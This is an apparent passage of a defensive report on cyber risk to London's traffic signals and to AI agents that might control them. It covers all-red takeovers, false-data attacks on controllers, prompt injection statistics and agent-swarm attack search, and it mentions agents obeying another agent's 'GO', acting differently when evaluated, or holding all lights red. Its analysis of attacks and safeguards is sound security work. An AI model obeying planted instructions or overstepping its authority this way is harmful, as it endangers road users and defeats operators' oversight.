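About 1,500 of the connected sites are pedestrian crossings, which always have a stage that stops the traffic. Some of the nearly 4,000 connected junctions also have a pedestrian stage that stops all vehicles. Others let people cross one road while traffic on another has green, and these may have no stage that stops all vehicles. At those junctions, an intruder could still hold one road at green and the others at red.

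Engineers decide such things site by site. TfL's configuration printout for one London junction has separate headings for the phases in each stage, the central system's control data, the priority of each mode and the extension of the all-red period. Someone would have to check thousands of these printouts to count the junctions that could go all-red.

A time limit on reds, set in the cabinet, would help, but the ST950's maximum green timers limit only greens. Pedestrian crossings may be better protected, because the printout also has headings for crossing times. If these times end the pedestrians' green locally, an intruder could only request it repeatedly.

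The central system might reject an absurd command, but neither TfL nor Yunex Traffic has said whether it does. The specifications for such systems are old. TRL (2026), the laboratory that developed SCOOT, advertises a rival central system that still complies with a functional specification from 1983, when few engineers would have worried about hostile commands. Suppliers can add checks that the specification doesn't require.

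Someone who could rewrite the configuration could add an all-red stage where none exists. Siemens requires the same button press to upgrade the ST950's built-in software as to change its safety timings, but a complete new configuration might still take effect remotely.

| Condition | What public documents confirm | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Central reach | The central system connects about 5,500 sites | How the other 900 work |
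| Authority to stop all vehicles | The central system requests stages, and crossings have one that stops traffic | How many junctions have such a stage, and whether the central system can request it |
| No time limit | Maximum green timers have no effect under central control on one common model | Whether London's platform or individual sites limit a long red |
| Authority to change the configuration | Safety timings and software upgrades need a button press on that model | Whether London allows a complete new configuration to take effect remotely |

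Turning every light red at all 6,400 sites is therefore very unlikely, but one actor with full control of the central system could plausibly stop traffic at a few thousand of them.

It would be hard to turn every light red by accident. SCOOT cannot request an endless pedestrian stage. A learned controller with a faulty score might choose all-red, but engineers would presumably install it at a few junctions first and notice the problem. A more likely accident is a fault that reaches every site at once, such as a bad update to the hosted platform or an error by one agent that can command stages across the whole city.

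### How fast the queues would grow

Suppose 600 vehicles an hour, or ten a minute, arrive in one lane at a junction where the light is stuck on red. If each vehicle takes up six metres, the queue grows by 60 metres a minute and reaches another junction 200 metres back in about 3.3 minutes. After ten minutes, 100 vehicles are waiting.

Once the light works again, the lane can release perhaps 900 vehicles an hour, which is roughly what a lane manages with green for half of each cycle. But 600 an hour are still arriving, so the queue shrinks by only five vehicles a minute and takes 20 minutes to clear. In general,

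clearing time = aR / (c − a)

where a is the rate of arrivals, R is how long the red lasted and c is the lane's capacity. The result depends heavily on the spare capacity, c − a.

| Arrivals per hour | Length of the red | Vehicles waiting | Capacity per hour afterwards | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 minutes | 100 | 900 | 20 minutes |
| 600 | 1 hour | 600 | 900 | 2 hours |
| 800 | 10 minutes | 133 | 900 | 80 minutes |
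| 600 | 10 minutes | 100 | 650 | 2 hours |

A real network would take longer to recover than the 20 minutes in the example, because blocked junctions reduce capacity. When the queue reaches the junction behind, some cars stop in the middle of it. Drivers on the cross street then can't move even on a green light, and their own queue grows back towards the next junction. Around a city block, four such queues can form a loop, with the tail of each blocking the front of another. Giving all four queues a green light doesn't free anyone until some drivers reverse or turn out of the loop. If capacity falls below the rate at which cars arrive, the queues keep growing even though every light is working.

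The example also assumes that cars keep arriving. If every light in the city were red, each junction would hold back the traffic that feeds the next one, and most cars would stop with the junction ahead still clear. Queues would build mainly where side roads, car parks and motorways fed in more vehicles. A partial red could cause worse congestion than a complete one, because the working junctions would keep sending cars into full streets. A complete red would have this advantage only while drivers obeyed the lights.

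### Evidence from Manhattan

No city is known to have had all its lights stuck at red, so the evidence on scale comes from models and other kinds of failure. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) modelled an attack that stalls cars at random across Manhattan.

A road becomes impassable when stalled cars happen to line up across all its lanes. For a two-lane road, the probability is

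P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n²), where q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

Here n is the number of stalled cars in each lane and L is the length of the road. The spacing s, 14 metres, is the smallest gap that lets a moving car weave between two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes, and q is the probability that a given pair is closer than s. With six stalled cars per lane on a one-kilometre road, q is only 2.8 per cent. But there are 36 possible pairs, so the probability that the road is blocked is about 64 per cent.

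The researchers blocked streets on a map of Manhattan with these probabilities and checked which junctions drivers could still reach. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces. That is about 10 per cent of the cars the streets can hold, or 30 per cent of the cars on them in moderate traffic. Drivers could reach a hospital or fire station from nearly everywhere when there were fewer than about 10 stalled cars per kilometre, but access fell sharply above about 13.

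David Yanni, one of the researchers, said in AIwire's *Hacker Traffic Havoc* that stalling 20 per cent of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and that stalling 10 per cent would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

These percentages don't transfer directly to traffic lights. A stalled car blocks the road until someone moves it, while a car at a red light can leave as soon as the light changes or the driver gets impatient and runs it. In other ways, the model underestimates the disruption. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, told AIwire that it left out traffic spilling from blocked roads into others. London also lacks a grid like Manhattan's, and Yunker said cities without one might suffer more.

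The sudden collapse would probably happen in London too, because a street network can absorb many blocked roads and then fail when a few more close. The collapse therefore wouldn't require stopping traffic at every site, and the 900 or so sites outside the central system offer little protection.

### Two real failures

On 28 August 2003, a wrongly fitted protective device cut the power to much of central and south London at 6.20 pm. The Irish Times' *London blackout affects 250,000* reported that 270 sets of traffic lights failed, about 4 per cent of today's total. Power returned after just over 30 minutes, but the London Assembly's *The power cut in London on 28 August 2003* (2004) found that the disruption lasted all night. According to The Independent, many commuters took three or four times as long as usual to get home.

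Most of that delay came from the railways. The Underground hardly ran again that evening, and thousands of people walked through the streets looking for another way home. The traffic lights were also dark rather than red, so drivers could negotiate their way across junctions. The power cut is better evidence of how long a city can take to recover from a short failure than of how much delay traffic lights cause.

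A failure in Montgomery County, in the Maryland suburbs of Washington, DC, involved the signals more directly. The county's central computer stopped working early on 4 November 2009. The lights kept running, but IEEE Spectrum's *Independent Computer Problems Snarl Commuter Travel In Washington, DC Area* reported that more than 750 of them did not change to their rush-hour settings at 3am. In the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic signals fixed after two painful days* (2009), a spokesman for the motoring organisation AAA called the result "absolute gridlock and chaos".

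The jams affected rush hours on two days. Nobody seems to have measured the extra delay, and a fault on Washington's Metro made the first day worse. Still, ordinary lights with the wrong timings nearly brought a county to a standstill. Holding a few thousand London lights at red would surely be worse, at least until someone released them.

### Ambulances, pedestrians and impatient drivers

British ambulance drivers can pass a red light on an emergency call if they take care, but the queue of cars at the light might block them. On a wide two-way road, an ambulance could probably use the other side, which would be fairly empty because no cars would be getting through the junction ahead. That would not work on a one-way street, beside a long traffic island, or after other drivers had moved into the junction and got stuck.

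Small delays at each junction add up. If an ambulance lost 45 seconds at each of eight junctions, it would reach its patient six minutes late, which can be fatal in cardiac arrest.

The risk to pedestrians depends on how the intruder turned the lights red. If the controller is holding its pedestrian stage, people see a green signal and reasonably think it is safe to cross. It is safe only until a driver decides the lights are broken and goes through. If the pedestrian signals are also red, people will eventually walk between the stopped cars. The London Assembly described "dangerous flows of people" across main junctions where the signals were out during the 2003 power cut.

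Drivers would start ignoring the red lights at different times. A driver at the front who has waited ten minutes may edge forward while someone on the cross street, who arrived a minute ago, still trusts the signal. Police officers could direct traffic by hand, but putting two at each of 4,000 junctions would take 8,000 officers at once. In 2003, when far fewer lights failed, there were no extra police on the streets.

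### How operators would notice

Turning every light red would be obvious within minutes. Controllers continually report to the central system, so thousands of sites would report long periods without a green for vehicles. Detectors in the road would show stationary cars, and the public would be calling. If an intruder had falsified the reports, staff could still check the streets by camera, because TfL and its partners have 813 camera sites across London, about one for every eight signal sites.

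Finding the cause would take longer. In Montgomery County, engineers still did not know what was wrong 20 hours after the computer failed. During London's power cut, the National Grid took 30 minutes to tell the police that the cause was not terrorism. Nobody told the city's radio stations, whose broadcasts might have kept some people off the roads. Staff facing an all-red would likewise have to decide whether the cause was a broken program or an attacker who might still be inside the system, and they might hesitate to disconnect London's signals before they knew.

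### What disconnection would do

They could probably disconnect the central system without knowing the cause. When its requests stop, each controller changes to a fall-back mode. Siemens requires the last mode on an ST950's list to be vehicle actuation or fixed-time working, so the controller always has a mode that needs no outside instructions. If the intruder had changed nothing in the cabinets, disconnecting the central system should restore green lights within a few minutes.

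It is less clear who could stop the requests. If an intruder had changed the passwords for the hosted platform, TfL's staff would need the supplier, the hosting company or the telecommunications provider to cut the connection. TfL has published no procedure for this, though it may well have one. Whether the all-red lasted ten minutes or two hours could depend on how quickly staff reached someone able to cut the connection.

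Disconnection would also take away the tools that staff use to clear a jam. They could no longer hold traffic back at the edge of a congested area or give an ambulance's route more green time. Each junction would follow its stored plan or its own detectors, and a plan written for a normal evening may work poorly in gridlock.

Montgomery County's rush-hour jams also show that fall-back modes work only as well as their settings allow. The Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again* (2010) reported a second failure of the same kind, when the county was three years into a $35 million project to let all its signals operate without the computer. London's stored plans change with the time of day, which should prevent similar jams if engineers have kept the plans up to date.

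### When staff would have to visit cabinets

Recovery would take much longer if an intruder had altered the controllers. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks as a Multi-Stage Security Game* that an attacker might change the remote passwords or break the communication links, so that staff would have to reset each device by hand.

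If 5,500 cabinets needed a visit and TfL's contractors could send out 50 crews, each fixing two sites an hour, the work would take 55 hours without a break, or about a week of eight-hour shifts. Traffic jams would also slow the crews as they drove between sites. They could start with the busiest junctions, so most of the benefit would come well before the last site was fixed.

Even without an attacker, a few sites often fail to recover with the rest. When Montgomery County restored its connection, most signals responded, but The Washington Times (2009) reported that staff still had to work on individual ones. The Underground had a similar problem in 2003. Its power returned at 6.51pm, but some lines had no service until after 10pm because staff had to reset the signalling by hand.

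### Would small hidden changes be worse?

Turning every light red attracts attention immediately, which limits how long it can last. An attacker who wanted to do more harm might make changes that nobody noticed. Thodi, Mulumba and Jabari (2020) modelled this choice in *Noticeability Versus Impact in Traffic Signal Tampering*. Their program starts from the best possible timings and looks for changes that reduce the number of vehicles getting through the network as much as possible while altering the signals as little as possible.

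Doing more harm conflicts with changing less, so the results form a curve showing the greatest harm possible for each amount of change. If the curve rises steeply at the start, a few well-chosen changes do a large share of the damage. The researchers found that small changes could severely disrupt traffic in their networks, and that longer attacks did more harm. The shape of the curves hardly depended on how much traffic there was.

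An irregular network with 23 junctions, the most in the study, was the most vulnerable to the first few changes but held up better than the others as changes accumulated. London's streets are also irregular, but the network's size may have affected the results too, so it's hard to say how much the layout mattered.

The study covers only attacks of 10 to 20 minutes on four invented networks of one-way, single-lane streets, each 2.5 square kilometres. It measures noticeability by counting altered signals, without testing whether an operator would notice them, and its model has no operator who responds. The hypothetical attacker also has perfect information about the traffic and the best timings. A real intruder would normally lack that information, but software that optimises a whole city's lights already holds much of it, so someone who took over such a system could use its traffic model to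 choose the changes.

In a more encouraging study, Laszka and colleagues simulated a month of normal traffic at one four-way junction and trained a detector to recognise it from the flow on each road. When an attacker altered 4.4 per cent of the signal schedule, the detector could find the change in about an hour, with settings that had produced no false alarms in another month of normal traffic. Larger changes did more total harm before detection, even when the detector caught them sooner, so an attacker would not do more harm by making smaller changes to delay detection.

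The detector would be much harder to run in London. The simulated junction had fixed timings and steady demand, while SCOOT adjusts London's timings by a few seconds all day, and roadworks, football matches and rain keep changing the traffic. A detector sensitive enough to find a small hostile change might raise so many false alarms across thousands of sites that staff stopped checking them.

The agent itself could cause the same kind of harm. A controller whose score left out the drivers on a side road would make their journeys slightly worse every day, without any attempt to hide it. A detector trained on traffic under that controller would treat those journeys as normal.

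TfL estimates that congestion costs London £3.9 billion a year, or about £10.7 million a day. As a rough comparison, suppose that an all-red made one day ten times as expensive, adding about £96 million, and that hidden changes to signal timings raised the cost of congestion by 5 per cent, or about £530,000 a day. The hidden changes would have to last about 180 days to do the same economic damage. They would be much less likely to trap an ambulance, so the all-red is the greater danger to life. But bad timings could plausibly last six months, because a junction could wait almost five years for its next review.

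## Can an agent be protected from false data and planted instructions?

An attacker may be able to cause months of bad signal timings without breaking into the central system, by supplying false information to software that is working as designed. Adaptive software sets the lights according to the measurements it receives, and a language-model agent would also act on reports, emails and notes.

### How false measurements mislead a controller

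In a false-data attack, an attacker feeds a control system invented or altered measurements so that it makes bad decisions. Suppose a controller gives the next ten seconds of green to the road with the longer reported queue. Four cars are waiting on the north road and 12 on the east road, so the east road should go first. The attacker adds ten false cars to the north road's report, bringing it to 14, and the controller gives the north road the green.

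The four real cars drive off, but the ten false ones stay in the report. From then on, the east road gets a green only when its queue is more than ten cars longer than the north road's. If ten cars a minute arrive on the east road, each driver there waits about a minute longer, because

extra wait = extra queue / rate of arrivals

A larger false count does more harm. A false report of 40 cars on the north road could keep the east road at red indefinitely, because a 200-metre lane holds only about 33 cars and the east queue could never grow longer than the false one. The cabinet's safety checks might not prevent this, because they allow a long red. But this type of controller always gives one road a green, so false queues alone would not turn every light red.

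SCOOT would be harder to mislead that badly, because it changes each timing by only a few seconds at a time. But an hour of false readings could presumably still shift its timings a long way.

### False reports from connected vehicles

An attacker can falsify a loop's readings only by tampering with the loop, its electronics or its communications. A connected vehicle, however, broadcasts its own position and speed by radio, so the data comes from a device that the attacker may own. This weakness is relevant to London because Fusion can use data from connected vehicles.

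Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. In field tests at junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6 per cent. When the researchers simulated a single car sending false data about its position and speed, total delay rose by up to 68.1 per cent. At that maximum, drivers would lose about 23.4 per cent more time than without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

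The car's messages carried valid digital signatures. A signature proves which device sent a message, but the message can still be false. The hardware enforced minimum and maximum green times throughout, but these limits did not prevent the jams.

One car had so much influence partly because the roadside computer was slow. It could plan only a few stages ahead, and it preferred plans that served every vehicle, so the last car to arrive could determine the whole plan. A faster computer would fix that. I-SIG also had to estimate how many cars without radios were waiting, based on the few cars that reported. This second weakness would last until nearly all cars had radios. In a simulation of a real junction, based on an hour of filmed traffic, queues of turning cars blocked whole approaches. During the jam, 22 per cent of vehicles took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half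 a minute.

### Attacks on learned controllers

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning, unlike I-SIG's fixed-rule optimiser, at a simulated junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller used reported queues and waiting times to choose one of eight safe combinations of green lights. The attacker could see only one approach to the junction and could only add false vehicles to that approach's report.

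| Reports the controller received | Average wait with 10 false vehicles per lane | Average wait with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random exaggeration | 9.8 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Exaggeration guided by an imitation of the controller | 15.4 seconds | 27.2 seconds |
| The largest allowed exaggeration every time | 17.5 seconds | 28.4 seconds |

The average wait was 5.3 seconds when reports were honest. The attacker gained almost nothing by building an imitation of the controller, because always reporting the longest allowed queue did as much harm. Keeping the controller's design secret would therefore be a poor defence.

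A driver might use this attack just to get home sooner, but its main effect was to delay other people. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

However, fixed timings at the same junction gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds, which is longer than even the worst result in the table. If an authority went back to fixed timings to avoid this attack, everyday waits in this simulation would be longer than waits under the attack. A well-tuned fixed plan might have narrowed the gap, and the study covers only one junction with no defences.

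A University of Minnesota simulation is less favourable to learned controllers. Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, modelled four junctions in Hennepin County with real peak and off-peak demand. They added false vehicles to the counts at all four junctions, at five attack levels averaging roughly one to five vehicles. They ran each level ten times for 45 simulated minutes. With accurate data, the learned controllers left fewer vehicles standing than fixed timings did. Their performance worsened steadily as the attacks grew, while the attacks did not affect fixed timings.

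Stern and Kiani show the size of the effect only in graphs. Their controllers had far less training than the one in Cologne, apparently about 2,000 steps compared with 100,000, which may have made them easier to mislead. At peak times, demand was so high that no controller, fixed or learned, kept the queues stable.

Fixed-time signals are safe from false measurements, but an intruder could still rewrite a fixed plan or change the signals directly, as the engineers in Los Angeles did. Stern's claim in CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* that fixed-time signals are "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" is therefore too broad.

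### Checking readings against the road

Unlike a rumour or an email, a reported queue has to obey physical laws. Cars cannot appear from nowhere, so

queue now = earlier queue + arrivals − departures

A lane delivers at most about one car every two seconds. If a report shows ten more cars in a single lane after ten seconds, at least five of them are false. Saleh and colleagues suggest limits of this kind as a simple first filter. An attacker could stay under the limit by adding one false car every few seconds, but a detector at the stop line would then count fewer departures than the reported queue implied, because the false cars would never cross it.

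*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, presents a fuller version of this check, built to counter the attacks on I-SIG. Roadside cameras confirm the positions of nearby vehicles, but they cover only about 100 metres. The radios reach more than 300, so an attacker can claim a position just outside the cameras' view. The detector estimates where each vehicle outside that view should be from the confirmed vehicles around it, using a model of how drivers follow one another. It then recalculates the signal plan without each suspicious vehicle to measure how much that vehicle changes the plan.

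In simulation, the detector caught at least 95 per cent of attacks, with false alarms in up to 7 per cent of cases. If London ran one check a minute at each of 4,000 junctions, that rate would produce up to 280 false alarms a minute, too many for staff to investigate. Software could ignore the suspect reports instead, and losing one car's accurate report would rarely matter.

Physical checks can fail if the attacker uses real data. *Secure Traffic Lights* (2020) describes a replay attack, in which someone records genuine loop readings and feeds them back later, and argues that detectors based on traffic models have trouble recognising it. If a quiet Sunday's readings were replayed on Monday morning, they would still be consistent with each other, so exposing them would take a separate source, such as a camera or the sensors at the next junction. Stern suggests that junctions compare their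 counts for this reason, although his simulation did not test the idea.

After a check finds bad readings, the controller still needs usable data. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reconstructs the likely true readings before the controller uses them. The software is a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, which learns to turn noisy data into clean data. In tests on simulated traffic from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, it reduced average travel time by 6.77 per cent under attack and by 12.75 per cent when sensors failed, compared with an earlier defence called RobustLight.

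The averages hide some failures. In one test, random noise in the readings raised average travel time in Hangzhou under a learned controller to 513 seconds, slightly worse than the 496 seconds under fixed timings. A version of MDRC that had never trained on Hangzhou's traffic increased it further, to 684 seconds. After training on 100 samples from the city, MDRC reduced it to 354 seconds. An authority would therefore need trustworthy local data before an attack began.

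MDRC also depends on an alarm from a separate detector. Li and colleagues left detection out of their tests, and the attacks they used targeted the controller rather than the reconstruction. They connected the system to real roadside radars and a commercial signal controller for just over nine hours, and estimated that processing took about 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, so speed should not be an obstacle.

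### Why a language model confuses data with commands

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text or data that a language-model agent reads, so that the agent follows them. For example, someone might report a fallen tree through a public web form and add a sentence telling the software to hold a nearby junction at red.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an older weakness in databases. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text as plain data. The solution works because the strict grammar of database languages separates a command from the data inside it.

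A language model receives the operator's instructions and outside data, such as a report of a fallen tree, as one long sequence of text, and ordinary language has no grammar that separates the two. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the model only learns a tendency to respect the labels, and the right wording may overcome it.

The distinction is even harder to make in a control room, because some of the text is supposed to affect the lights. If an engineer writes "keep the north side red until the crane has gone", the note contains both a fact and a request. An agent that ignored every request would be much less useful. Whether it should comply depends on who wrote the note, and the agent can't establish that from the words alone.

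Planted instructions could arrive in several ways:

- Members of the public can submit incident reports or write social media posts that the agent monitors.
- Anyone who knows the address can send an email, and a message from a contractor's hacked account would look genuine.
- Contractors write maintenance notes, which the agent might read weeks later.
- Another agent might pass on an instruction from something it has read, much as one of OpenAI's agents treated another's "GO" as authorisation.

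### How often planted instructions work

Early tests used fixed lists of attacks, which by mid-2025 had largely stopped working on the best models. But real attackers can reword their text after each failure. In autumn 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences this way. According to the original papers, most of these defences had stopped nearly all attacks, but most now failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

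Three studies show how much persistence matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents on web pages, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for wording that worked.

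| Study | Attempts counted | Most resistant model | Least resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | One | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Up to 64 per task | Claude Sonnet 5: 30.7% | 95.4% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Up to 320 per scenario | Gemini 4 Argon: 34% | Gemini 3.6 Flash and three open-weight models: 99% |

The low figures in the first row are less reassuring than they look. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

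1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. This simplifies by assuming that attempts are independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Attacks also succeed more often when more capable models devise them. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts when weaker Gemini models searched for the wording, but only 87 per cent when the attacking agents used Argon itself. An authority that tested its agent in 2026 would have to test it again when better models appeared.

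Kurakin and colleagues switched off all defences outside the model and gave the planted commands harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. Models might resist more strongly if the planted command looked dangerous. In traffic control, a planted command often wouldn't look dangerous, because a harmful command to extend a green light looks just like a useful one.

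Added safeguards make single attacks much less likely to succeed, but repeated attempts can still defeat them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.5 per cent. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface with safeguards on, it reports a success rate of 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt. All 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment, which suggests that limiting an agent's environment may matter as much as improving the model.

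Someone attacking London's lights would probably find it harder to keep trying than these researchers did. They would have to send a report, watch the street and guess whether it had worked, and hundreds of strange reports might attract attention. But they could practise first on a public copy of the same model. Practising on a different model might help too, since *BrowseSafe++* found working attacks against all seven models on 28 per cent of the tasks.

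The risk also depends on the agent's task. Attacks meant to change something in an application succeeded on 7.9 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 40.6 per cent for attacks meant only to alter its answer. An agent that advises staff may therefore be easier to corrupt than one that acts, although staff can reject its advice. Vague tasks are also riskier. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks on banking tasks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action open, but 13.9 per cent when the user specified everything. An instruction such as "Clear the jam on Euston Road" is closer to the open-ended tasks.

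### Separating text from the power to act

One defence is a filter that looks for suspicious text before the agent reads it. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack with fixed wording on one model, but the model's success on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attackers who adapted their wording still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. A filter this strict would probably discard many genuine incident reports.

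Other designs accept that planted text may fool the model, and use ordinary software to restrict what happens next. Narisetty and colleagues explain them with a rule from the 1970s about the integrity of information. If I(x) is the level of trust in an input x, then anything the agent produces from several inputs has the trust level of the worst one:

I(output) = min[I(x₁), I(x₂), …, I(xₙ)]

An important action requires a high trust level. If the agent reads a tweet and then proposes to change a traffic-light stage, the program blocks the proposal, however convincing the agent's reasons are. An authorised person can still approve it.

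A design called CaMeL tracks where each piece of information came from and checks this before every action. In a standard test, it completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded against it. It also processed almost three times as much text, which would add cost and perhaps delay.

Progent, another design, applies rules to each action. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open-weight model, and it cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers used only one template for the adapted attacks. Most results for such designs come from fixed lists of attacks, the same kind of test that had made the twelve earlier defences look strong.

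The idea is fairly easy to apply to a control room. One language model reads public reports but has no access to the lights. It can only fill in a form with a location from a list of 6,400 sites, one of ten types of incident, and a severity from one to five. A second model plans the response from the form and never reads the reports. None of the form's 320,000 possible entries is a command to turn a light red.

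An attacker could still make the first model report a serious crash that never happened. But the planted instruction then produces a false measurement, which staff or software can check against detectors and cameras. If cars are moving normally past the supposed crash, the report is probably false.

The form also discards a lot of useful information. It has no place for the engineer's note about the crane or for many details of a burst water main, the kind of event for which a language-model agent would be most useful. An authority could let the second model read notes from verified staff, but an attacker who stole a staff account could then send it planted instructions.

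### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | False readings have no effect | All the benefit of responding to traffic | Changes to the plan itself |
| Physical limits on readings | The controller ignores impossible queues | Some genuine readings lost | Plausible false queues |
| Comparison with other sensors | Nothing certain | Extra sensors and false alarms | Lies that match every sensor used |
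| Reconstruction of readings | Nothing certain | Local training data | Attacks that no detector notices |
| Training the model to resist instructions | Nothing certain | Repeated testing and retraining | Persistent or more capable attackers |
| Filtering text | Nothing certain | Less useful work, by 35 percentage points in one test | Reworded instructions |
| Separating text from action | Untrusted text cannot authorise a protected action, if the labels and rules are correct | Fewer completed tasks and more processing | False facts, and harmful actions that the rules allow |

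The guarantee in the last row is valuable because it holds however persuasive the planted text is, but it relies on people labelling every source correctly. In one design that Narisetty and colleagues examined, unlabelled information counts as trusted, so one missing label could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

There is no comparable guarantee that a report from a sensor or a person is true. An authority can only make deception harder, by requiring agreement between sources that one attacker is unlikely to control. This is practical for a traffic queue, because a detector loop in the road, a camera and sensors at the next junction can all measure the same cars. If an email announces roadworks for next week, there may be nothing on the street to measure yet, and someone would have to phone the contractor to confirm it.

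A single planted instruction could also do wider damage than a false queue, because it could affect every junction that the agent controls. A false queue mainly affects one junction and its neighbours, so an attacker would have to falsify many sources, or one feed that many junctions share, to disrupt a whole city. If the agent can command stages across London, one email could in principle request the all-red from the thought experiment, which false cars would be unlikely to produce, however many there were.

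## What safeguards such a deployment needs

Checks and tests cannot guarantee that an agent will receive only true information or keep to its task, so an authority using one has to limit the harm it can do when something goes wrong. In London, that mostly means deciding which commands the agent can send, how many junctions it can affect at once, and how quickly staff can take back control.

### What governments advise

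In 2025, CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, and eight partner agencies, including Britain's NCSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists automated traffic flow among the systems that can physically harm people. Because language models can make up plausible but false information, the agencies advise that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies also want a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and a way to return every AI-assisted process to ordinary automation or manual control.

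The definition of a safety decision at a junction is not entirely clear. The signal controller already handles the obvious ones, such as the length of the intergreen, but an agent that holds an ambulance's route at red for 20 minutes could also kill someone. If every decision with that potential counts, a language-model agent should never command stages. A looser reading would allow it to do so if simpler equipment enforces every limit that protects life. Safeguards for the higher levels of authority only make sense on this looser reading.

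Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote the other guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guide covers agents in IT environments, according to the New Zealand notice of its publication, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), so it fits traffic signals less closely. It sorts the risks into five groups, all of which have equivalents in London.

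| Risk group | The agencies' example | A possible equivalent in London |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a purchasing agent's broad access | A thief uses the agent's account to command stages, although its job only requires changing timings |
| Design and configuration | An agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | The agent keeps its emergency powers after the emergency ends |
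| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts | The agent prevents collisions by holding everyone at red |
| Structural | Agents accept each other's invented results | One agent reports a crash that never happened, and others divert traffic around it |
| Accountability | Several agents make a decision together and nobody can trace the error | Staff can't tell whether a sensor, the model or a colleague caused a bad plan |

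The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Taken literally, this advice would rule out an agent that controls London's traffic lights. Both guides are voluntary and rest on expert judgement. Neither measures how much any safeguard reduces the risk, so an authority would have to work that out for itself.

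### A plan for each level of authority

Each row of this plan adds to the safeguards in the rows above it.

| Level of authority | Safeguards to add | Failures they address | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising staff | No connection from the agent to the lights; a trial in which it only recommends | Direct harm from false data, planted instructions or a bad goal | Convincing bad advice |
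| Setting timings within limits | An account that can do nothing else; short-lived credentials; fixed ranges | Stolen passwords, forgotten permissions and neglected side roads | Small harmful changes inside the ranges |
| Commanding stages | A command filter; a local time limit on red; a manual disconnect | City-wide all-red | Harm just below the limits, and misuse of emergency exceptions |
| Changing the configuration | No direct access; an engineer activates each change at the roadside | Rewritten safety limits | Mistakes that engineers approve |

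### Advising staff

An agent that only gives advice needs traffic data but no connection to the signals. CISA and its partners recommend that the control network send copies of its data to the AI system without letting that system connect back. An intruder who took over the agent could then read the data and corrupt the advice, but could not use the agent's connection to reach the lights.

An authority should start with a trial in which the agent only recommends actions, even if it plans to give the agent more power later. Staff would handle each incident as usual and see the agent's proposal afterwards, so that it didn't influence their decision. Engineers could then compare the staff's plan with the agent's in simulation. They should also count how often the agent tried to exceed its intended powers, which might be more useful than measuring how much time it would have saved.

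A trial in which the agent only proposes changes can miss some risks. Traffic can't respond to changes that nobody makes, so the trial can't reveal a feedback loop with navigation apps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. An attacker also has good reason to wait until the agent controls real equipment.

### When human approval works

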